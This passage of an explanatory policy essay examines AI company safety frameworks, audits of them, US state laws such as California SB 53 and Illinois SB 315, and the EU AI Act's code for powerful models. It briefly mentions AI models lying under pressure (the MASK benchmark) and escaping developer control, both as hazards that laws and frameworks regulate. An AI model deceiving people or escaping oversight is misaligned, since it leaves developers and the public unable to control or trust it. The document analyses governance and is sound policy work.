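Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met its requirements. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

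The companies scored worst on securing their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had met a commitment. A company might protect its weights well but say nothing about it, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The low scores are therefore good evidence that outsiders could not check whether companies kept their promises, but weak evidence that companies broke them. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

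The commitments did not specify what would count as adequate red-teaming, so the study's researchers had to write the criteria themselves. This makes their scores less circular than a company's own report, but a company can reply that it never agreed to those criteria.

### From hazard to decision

A frontier safety framework is meant to make a company's promises more specific before a dangerous model exists. The company names a hazard and describes a *threshold*, usually a capability that would make the hazard much worse. It then tests its models for that capability. If a model reaches the threshold, certain safeguards must be in place before the company goes further, and somebody decides whether they are good enough.

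The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework illustrates each step. For biological and chemical weapons, one of the hazards it covers, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI first runs automated tests and can follow them with closer study, such as probing by experts. Before release, a model at this level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

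The process can lead a company to act cautiously. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice in this way, but it treated the system as High and turned on the corresponding safeguards. Under the framework, nobody outside OpenAI could have required it to do so.

OpenAI makes all five choices in this example. Deciding what counts as "meaningful" help and what would "sufficiently minimize" the risk takes judgement. A stated risk tolerance would connect these two judgements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, describes how this should work. A company expresses its tolerance as a probability and a severity. It then pairs each danger threshold with a required level of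 protection and uses a model of how harm could occur to show that the protection keeps the risk within the tolerance.

A risk tolerance lets a company work out how effective its safeguards must be. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company expects 20 people a year to make a serious attempt to use its model for a biological attack, and that without safeguards the model would give each of them a 1% chance of succeeding where they would otherwise fail. That is 0.2 expected attacks a year. If the company tolerates no more than 0.001 a year, or one attack in a thousand years, its safeguards must stop 99.5% of the attempts. Safeguards that stopped 99%, only half a percentage point less, would leave twice the tolerated risk.

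If a company never states its risk tolerance, outsiders see only its safeguards. They cannot tell whether a figure such as 99% was calculated or was just what the engineers could achieve by the release date. Stelling and colleagues say that a company without an explicit tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards it picks.

Even with a stated tolerance, the figures of 20 people and 1% would be guesses. If 200 people tried, the same safeguards would leave ten times the risk. But an outsider could more easily dispute such guesses if the company published them.

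### Room for discretion

Many frameworks leave the company free to decide late in the process. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major actions, including a pause in development. The frameworks often don't make clear who makes the final decision or who could veto it. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. This is understandable when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but outsiders cannot assess them until the dangerous model exists.

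A precisely worded commitment can also leave a company a great deal of discretion. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI set the limit for release at a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a published benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Anybody can check a result against this limit, but xAI chose both the benchmark and the limit.

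Several companies have also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. When OpenAI published its April 2025 framework, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework allows this only if OpenAI confirms what the competitor has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the competitor.

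Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause in 2025. If another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" and would then press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was broader, in that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

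The argument for these clauses is based on *marginal risk*, the risk that one company adds to what already exists. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a second company prevents little harm by training its own model to refuse. The more careful company may also lose customers to the less careful one and have less influence over how the industry develops.

This argument is stronger when the competitor's lapse is permanent. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but a company that offers its model only through its own website can still fix it. The company has less reason to do so once its rivals have lowered their standards to match. A second unsafe model also adds some risk, since it may help with tasks at which the first one fails.

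Suppose four companies each have safeguards that stop 99% of dangerous requests, and all four have adopted OpenAI's clause. A fifth company then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. Each of the four could drop to 61% if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. An auditor checking for conformity would correctly report that each had followed its framework. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could collectively weaken standards over time.

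Such a standard is not circular in the usual sense, because the company does not choose what its competitors do. But the least careful competitor sets the new reference point, which is unrelated to how much risk the public should bear.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating risks, treating risks, and governance. For each company and criterion, they published a score, their reasoning, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

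Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion. This ceiling was 54%, three times the median. Suppose, for example, that one company scores 80% for its risk officer and 10% for its search for unknown hazards, while another scores 0% and 60%. With equal weights they average 45% and 30%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 70%.

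| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

At least one company has already made each of these promises, which makes it harder to argue that better frameworks are impractical. This point is strongest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from older industries. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which large firms in other fields have had for decades.

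Risk analysis and evaluation includes setting a risk tolerance and turning it into thresholds, which serve as the company's pass mark. Even the imaginary company scored only 39% here, and every real company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies cannot fix this by copying one another, because none of them does it well. Risk analysis and evaluation also matters most for the Seoul commitments, whose signatories agreed to say what level of risk is intolerable.

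The researchers scored only documents, so a company that does careful work but writes little about it would score low, and a company that ignores its own excellent framework would score high. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn credit for stating a clear risk tolerance even if that tolerance was alarmingly high. Scoring also involved judgement, although others can check the published reasoning.

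SaferAI also helped shape the standard. The criteria follow a framework for managing AI risk proposed earlier in 2025 by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and others. The companies did not choose these criteria, so the scores are not circular, but the criteria may not suit AI. Aviation could work out tolerable failure rates from decades of accidents, while developers of frontier AI have no comparable record. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

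The scores are also for the 2025 versions of the frameworks, which companies revise often. Anthropic rewrote its policy and changed its thresholds in 2026, so its 34% score is for an older version.

### Learning by revising

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account. Defenders of voluntary frameworks can accept much of this. Nobody knew in 2023 how to write a good threshold, and a company that could never revise its first attempt would either write something very vague or be stuck with its mistakes. Publishing a threshold also gives outsiders something to compare, because a company that lowers its standards then has to change the text or break its commitment. If there is no written policy, outsiders may never find out that the standards were lowered.

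OpenAI's April 2025 revision is a good test of this defence because the December 2023 version is also public. Some of the changes seem to reflect what OpenAI had learned. It cut the four risk levels to the two that required it to act, added formal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and included a list of changes.

Other changes relaxed the rules. The 2023 version covered persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe, and OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" for it after safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the hazards it tracked under the framework and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users. A model too persuasive to release under the 2023 version could therefore pass under the 2025 one. OpenAI had rated two of its 2024 models, GPT-4o and o1, "medium" for persuasion, one level below "high".

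The timing does not prove that OpenAI changed its framework to accommodate its next model. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for this kind of catastrophic risk. That view is reasonable, because propaganda spreads gradually and a company can respond to it after release. But people outside OpenAI could not tell whether this was the reason, and they could see the change only because OpenAI had published both versions of the framework.

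OpenAI announced the change on persuasion, but its list of changes left out another one. In 2023 it had promised to test versions of its models *fine-tuned*, or trained further, for a particular kind of misuse, because such versions show the worst a model could do. The 2025 text kept this promise only for models whose weights OpenAI would release. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, publicly pointed out the omission. There may have been a good reason for this change too, since the tests are expensive and most users cannot retrain a model that runs on OpenAI's computers.

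The defence holds up well on the narrow point that publication lets outsiders notice changes. Adler needed the old text to discover that OpenAI had weakened a promise without advertising it. But he had no power to restore the original promise. Some US states have since passed laws that penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but OpenAI replaced its framework with a new version rather than breaking it.

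Outsiders are also less likely to notice when a company changes how it interprets a threshold without changing the wording. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on "meaningful" help to a novice. If its staff counted a 20% improvement in a novice's success rate as meaningful one year and required 40% the next, the published text would stay the same. A change to a numerical limit shows in the text. xAI's limit of one lie in two is very lax, but if the company raised it to two in three, anyone who compared the two versions would see the change.

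## US state laws that enforce a company's own framework

Three US states have made frontier safety frameworks compulsory for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028. Under each law, the company writes its own framework but can be fined for breaking it. Illinois will also require an annual independent audit.

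### What the legislatures fixed

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the text of the California law. The law's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

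The legislature chose the hazards, at least in outline, and listed ten topics that every framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic. A company must have thresholds, for instance, but it decides where to set them, which tests show that a model has reached them, and which safeguards then apply. The use of national and international standards is another of the ten topics, so a company need only describe its approach to them.

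The law firm briefing Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, which overlap heavily.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
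| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Who sets tests, thresholds and safeguards | Company | Company | Company |

Lawyers disagree about whether New York defines catastrophic risk the same way California does. Latham & Watkins treats the two definitions as the same, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give New York's threshold as 100 people.

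### What the Illinois auditor judges

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire a third party each year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section, Section 10, covers frameworks, reports on new models, the audit itself, and false statements. The rules on reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and registering with the state are in other sections. The audit therefore does not cover them, although both law firms describe it as covering the whole act.

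Section 10 requires a company to publish a framework and comply with it. The auditor therefore checks whether the company met the legislature's own requirements, such as covering all ten topics in the framework and publishing a report with each new model. These requirements mostly concern documents. The auditor also checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework, which is a standard the company wrote itself.

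Neither job includes judging whether the framework is good enough, so SB 315 requires a conformity audit rather than an adequacy assessment. The word "adequacy" appears in Section 10 only in the list of topics, which requires the company to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards before releasing a model. An auditor can confirm that the review took place without agreeing with its conclusion.

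Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a company's models, which could let an auditor look beyond the company's own framework. Suppose a company announces that its model gives no useful help with weapons, but its own test results suggest otherwise. An auditor who compared the two could report a violation regardless of the framework's contents, because the framework does not determine whether the announcement is true. However, the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and auditors may prefer to check only compliance with the framework, which is easier.

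The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", a phrase the act does not define. In law, it generally means meeting the essential requirements and falling short only in minor ways. If a framework requires 40 hours of expert probing before each release and one team stops after 39, an auditor would probably find substantial compliance. If the company skips the probing for one release out of four, the answer is much less clear, and the auditor has to decide.

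The report must also describe any "material deviations" and the reasons for them. The first version of the audit clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), was stricter. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed it on May 11, and it would have required auditors to report any noncompliance they identified. The penalties clause does not include the word "substantially", so the attorney general could in principle pursue a lapse that an auditor considered minor, though the auditor may have left it out of the report.

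The final text has better rules on independence than the May version. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor needs experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and must disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, so some conflict of interest remains.

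The final text also gives the company more control over what others see. The company can restrict the auditor's note-taking and redact the report, even the copy for state officials, for reasons that include protecting trade secrets. The May version would have let the state see everything except what federal law required the company to withhold.

### Whether auditing standards exist

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are the profession's rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting an opinion. Financial auditors check accounts against a separate set of rules, generally accepted accounting principles, which defines correct accounts. The client does not write either set of rules.

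An auditor of a frontier AI company can borrow the first kind of standard from accounting, but for the second kind has little besides the act's list of topics and the company's own framework. The accounting rules could still help, because they require American accountants who certify something other than financial statements to use criteria that are objective and reasonably measurable. An audit firm that applied this rule to a vague framework might have to report that it could not audit parts of the framework. It is unclear whether the act requires auditors to do this.

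Accepted standards exist for auditing in general, but there are no comparable ones for frontier AI, where specialised methods are at an early stage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes a summary of public comments to a state working group on AI, which mentions an "immature third-party evaluation ecosystem" and a lack of evaluation standards. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

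### Why penalties reward vague drafting

Suppose two developers, Kestrel and Linnet, publish frameworks. Kestrel promises to test every new model on a particular set of 200 tasks related to building biological weapons, and not to release any model that completes more than 40. Linnet writes that it assesses such risks by methods it considers appropriate and "may" consult outside experts.

Kestrel's next model completes 43 tasks. Its managers decide that several of the tasks were badly worded, and they release the model. Linnet runs no comparable test, consults nobody, and releases a model that would have completed 90. Kestrel has broken its framework and can be fined. Linnet has not broken its own, because that framework says only that Linnet "may" take such steps. In Illinois, Kestrel's audit report would describe a material deviation and Linnet's could be clean, so a customer comparing the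 reports would probably trust the more dangerous model.

The attorney general might reply that Linnet has no real framework. The California and Illinois laws define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a court could decide that Linnet's sentences lack the detail to qualify. Linnet could avoid this problem by adding detail about committees and meetings while keeping its promises about testing vague.

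Specific promises also carry a risk for a company that tries to keep them. Suppose Kestrel makes 12 checkable promises for each release, Linnet makes two, and each company releases four models a year. If either has a 2% chance of slipping on any one promise, and the slips are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is:

- Kestrel, with 48 promises to keep: 1 − 0.98^48, or about 62%
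- Linnet, with eight: 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%

If Kestrel halved its chance of slipping, to 1%, it would still have a 38% chance of a breach. Its lawyers could reduce that risk much more easily by replacing "will" with "may".

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks and found that wording of this kind was already common before the laws took effect. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites "we may also solicit external expert input" as an example of a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit. Companies already had reasons to write this way, including real uncertainty about which tests work, and the laws add a financial one.

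The fines are small. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum at which these duties apply, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. A published finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably do it more harm. Annual audits make such a finding more likely, which gives companies more reason to keep their promises but also more reason to make fewer of them.

A company can also change its framework. California and Illinois require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This requirement would have helped in 2025, when OpenAI revised its framework and left a weakened promise out of its list of changes. But nobody has to accept the justification, and neither law expressly makes the company wait for publication before relying on the new text. Kestrel could try to raise its limit from 40 tasks to 50 on Monday, release the model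 on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. Whether it had broken its framework would then depend on which version a court thought was in force.

### What pushes the other way

The bans on false statements limit how much a company can use a vague framework for publicity. Linnet can avoid promising to test its models, but it cannot then advertise that it tests them rigorously. The bans do little if Linnet says nothing, or if its claims are as vague as its framework, because a claim such as "we take safety seriously" is hard to prove false.

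Publication probably does more. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Linnet would have to disclose in its summary that nobody outside the company took part, and journalists and customers could compare that summary with Kestrel's. Companies can redact these documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

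Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois let an employee who works on critical safety risks report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general even if the company has kept every promise in its framework. If a member of Linnet's safety team made such a report, the attorney general would know about the danger but might have no violation to prosecute, because neither law forbids a company to release a dangerous model. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would also have stopped companies from using contracts to silence outside firms that assess their risks, but the final law protects only employees.

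Reputation gives some companies a reason to write specific frameworks. Several had published detailed frameworks before any state required one, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315 while much of the industry opposed it. A company that already makes detailed promises would have to publicly defend withdrawing them. These pressures are strongest for well-known companies with existing frameworks. A developer writing its first framework in 2028 could be vague from the start because it would have no earlier promises to withdraw.

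### How two states dropped their audits

California's legislature first passed an audit requirement in 2024, as part of SB 1047. The bill would have made developers hire third-party auditors, created a state board to set auditing standards, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state, rather than companies, would have set both the auditing standards and the rule on release, although someone would still have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing among other things that it could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models.

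Senator Scott Wiener followed his SB 1047 with a narrower bill, SB 53. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding annual audits to the bill, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The committee's analysis compared developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. Auditors would have checked whether a company followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was "sufficiently clear" to support meaningful conclusions about the company's practices.

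That second check directly addressed the problem of Linnet. The July draft also required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to state what they would do when a model reached each threshold. The September 5 amendments to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) put the final scheme in place. The enacted law includes no audit or test of clarity, and companies need only describe how they "approach" each topic. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that the law makes companies disclose their intentions but does not provide for verifying their compliance.

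The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required an independent audit of compliance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written while the act awaited the governor's decision, describes other strict provisions, including a ban on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of those amounts and dropped the audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes the loss of the audit to months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. In 2026 a New York State Senate bill, *S. 10373*, again proposed outside verifiers, though developers could choose their own until 2029.

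Illinois legislators kept the audit but delayed its start from 2027 to 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

### Whether audits are premature

Several industry groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 315, arguing that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards to audit against. In July 2026 two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), raised practical objections to a similar clause in a Massachusetts bill. That bill would have started audits in January 2027, less than six months later, so the objection about timing was stronger there than in Illinois.

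The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives two replies. The first is that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will create demand for auditors and better methods. This is plausible, and the California committee reasoned similarly. But the committee allowed more than four years, while Illinois allows about 18 months, so early audits may be poor.

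The second reply to the objection about missing safety standards is that SB 315 requires little. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without an agreed definition of a safe model. This answers the objection well, but only because the audit does not assess whether the framework is adequate. That limit makes the audit feasible in 2028, and it will also make the result circular.

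The center accepts that the audit is modest and that experts still dispute safety benchmarks. It wants companies to make concrete commitments and suggests that the responsible Illinois agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. It also calls on other states to set "substantive standards" for what counts as an adequate framework, but does not say what those standards should be. A legislature that tried to write a pass mark for biological weapons tests would face the same disputes over benchmarks.

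A state could begin with the test of clarity that California abandoned. Legislators can require every framework to name its tests, set a limit, and specify what happens when a model exceeds it, without knowing whether the right limit is 20 tasks or 40. Linnet would then have to make commitments specific enough that outsiders could tell if it broke them. It could still choose a limit as lax as 190 tasks out of 200, but outsiders would be able to see that limit, as they can with xAI's limit on dishonesty.

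## The EU AI Act: missing standards and a code that companies fill in

The US state laws leave almost all the technical content to a company's own framework. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties of its own on two kinds of AI. *High-risk systems* are products for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications. *General-purpose models* power chatbots like ChatGPT, and the strictest rules apply to those powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. For high-risk systems, European standards bodies were supposed to define adequate testing, but most of their standards do not exist yet. For the most powerful models, a code of practice lets each company define acceptable risk, though the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can challenge that definition.

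### How harmonised standards should work

In EU product law, legislators often state a general duty and leave the detail to a *harmonised standard*. For example, the law says that toys for children under three must not have parts a child could choke on. The toy standard describes a small test cylinder, and no loose part may fit inside it. A toymaker can prove safety in another way, but if it follows the standard, it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume the toy meets the legal duty unless somebody shows otherwise.

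The cylinder lets an inspector compare the toy with something the toymaker did not choose, as Just Security's test for circularity requires. The AI Act copies this design. It sets general duties in areas such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the details.

Harmonised standards can still be lenient. Just Security points out that industry participants in the working groups have incentives to keep specifications loose. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) also raises concerns about the process. But no provider can write a standard alone, and anyone can see when a product departs from one.

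### Which systems need an outside assessor

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps a bank refuse a loan. The provider of any of these systems can assess it alone and declare that it complies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that among the standalone uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor. The Act calls these government-approved assessors *notified bodies*.

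| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, public benefits and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider does not fully apply them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

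Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product, and adding high-risk AI does not take that option away.

The Act has a safeguard against missing standards only for biometric systems. If no standard exists for such a system, the provider cannot assess it alone, and a notified body must be involved. That body would also lack a standard to apply, so it would have to decide for itself what the Act's general duties require. The provider of a hiring tool still assesses it alone, even when there is no standard to measure it against.

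Under certain conditions, a provider can also conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, which exempts the system from most of the duties. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

### Missed deadlines and a postponement

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the delay in the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a new one in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The regulation's preamble gives the late standards as one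 reason.

One harmonised standard, EN 18286, now exists. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced it on October 19, 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. It can help an inspector judge whether a company has sound procedures, but a quality management standard isn't meant to set an acceptable error rate for a hiring tool. The other standards were still in development in October.

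There is a good argument for the postponement. If the duties had applied in August 2026, thousands of providers might have certified their systems against definitions they had just written, and those definitions could have become hard to replace. The Commission first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with the new dates as the latest possible ones. But the final text fixes the dates, so the duties begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. The regulation requires the Commission to have standards, guidance or other support in place by then.

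In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) complains that the EU's postponement only gave it more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would probably not want stricter standards. Her criticism holds whether or not the Act demands too much, because a provider that does not know what "appropriate" accuracy means in 2026 may not know in 2027.

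Under a further exemption, a provider whose system reaches the market before the new dates can keep selling new copies without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without having to show that it is accurate. But companies update software often, so many will lose this exemption fairly soon.

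The amending regulation also gives providers more freedom in how they monitor their systems after they go on sale. The original Act required the Commission to write a mandatory template for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2027, so that each provider can tailor its monitoring to its own organisation.

### What a provider decides about accuracy

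The hiring tool in the NIST example rejected 12% of qualified applicants. Under the AI Act, the company that made the tool would be the provider, and Article 15 would require the tool to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The provider must state that level and the metric it used in the instructions for customers. Without a standard, the provider has to settle several questions itself.

The provider first has to decide who counts as qualified. It could use the judgement of experienced recruiters or track how well hired applicants performed, but the second method leaves out everyone the employers rejected. The provider also chooses the metric and, like Cedar in the NIST example, could pick one that makes its system look good.

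The provider also has to decide whether to report results by group. Suppose that 90% of qualified applicants are under 50, and that the tool wrongly rejects 10% of them and 30% of those 50 or older. The overall rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%, or 12%. If the provider publishes only that figure, it has stated the tool's accuracy correctly, but customers won't learn that the tool wrongly rejects qualified older applicants at three times the rate of younger ones. The Act requires providers to state performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and the provider is the first to judge when that is.

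Finally, the provider has to decide whether 12% is good enough. The Act requires it to test against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand. This prevents it from setting the pass mark after seeing the result, but the provider still chooses the threshold and can set it at 15% as easily as 5%.

Accuracy can also conflict with human oversight. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, and Just Security asks what a provider should do when humans cannot effectively oversee the most accurate system. Suppose the provider has two versions of its hiring tool. One wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants but gives reasons that a recruiter can check. The other wrongly rejects only 8% but gives no usable reasons, so recruiters cannot correct its mistakes.

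The first version is the better choice only if recruiters catch more than a third of its mistakes. Catching half would cut its error rate to 6%, but catching a quarter would cut it only to 9%. The provider has to guess the share of mistakes recruiters will catch in offices it has never visited, where they may be too busy to read the reasons. A standard could require the provider to measure this share in a trial with real recruiters.

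The legislators were able to write specific oversight rules. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An inspector can check this without reading the provider's views on human oversight.

For most other systems, the provider records its decisions in technical documentation. A national authority can demand those documents, disagree with them and order corrections. But an authority that thinks 12% is too high would have to argue from the word "appropriate", while the provider could produce a detailed file explaining why 12% suits the tool's purpose. In practice, that file could come to define the duty, though Just Security notes that providers take a risk because a court or regulator may reject their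 definitions. That risk gives a cautious provider some reason to be stricter.

### A code for the most powerful models

The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Commission directs companies to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts wrote with input from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies. The Commission published the Code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

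Following the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity. The amending regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Companies therefore have less certainty than a toymaker has, but the AI Office can more easily find a company's approach inadequate.

The Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, has systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework for assessing and limiting the risks and gives it to the AI Office. Before releasing a model, the signatory identifies the risks, evaluates the model and decides whether each risk is acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced that risk.

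The company does not fully control which hazards it considers, because the Code requires every signatory to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before it signed. Harmful manipulation is closely related to persuasion, so by signing, OpenAI agreed to assess much of what it had dropped. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more discretion over those.

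The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each of the four hazards, it defines *risk tiers*, levels of danger described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company explains which tiers are acceptable and includes a safety margin for uncertainty. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

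The Code rules out the vaguest kind of framework. A promise that it "may" consult experts, like that of Linnet, the imaginary developer from the section on state laws, would not count as a measurable tier. Linnet could still declare a model acceptable if it completes fewer than 190 of 200 weapons-related tasks, then add a safety margin of five tasks and treat 185 as the limit. The AI Office could reject this limit because the Code requires "appropriate" tiers, but the Code gives no number that the Office could cite.

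Outside interpretation can make the Code more specific without changing its text. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) does this for the commitment on who manages risk inside a company. The Code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The study turns these into a detailed checklist, using related law and practices from other safety-critical industries to interpret them. A similar study of risk tiers for AI models would be more useful against circularity, but it would be much harder to write because older industries have no comparable limits.

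### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Signatories to the code must run evaluations that are at least "state of the art", using methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions.

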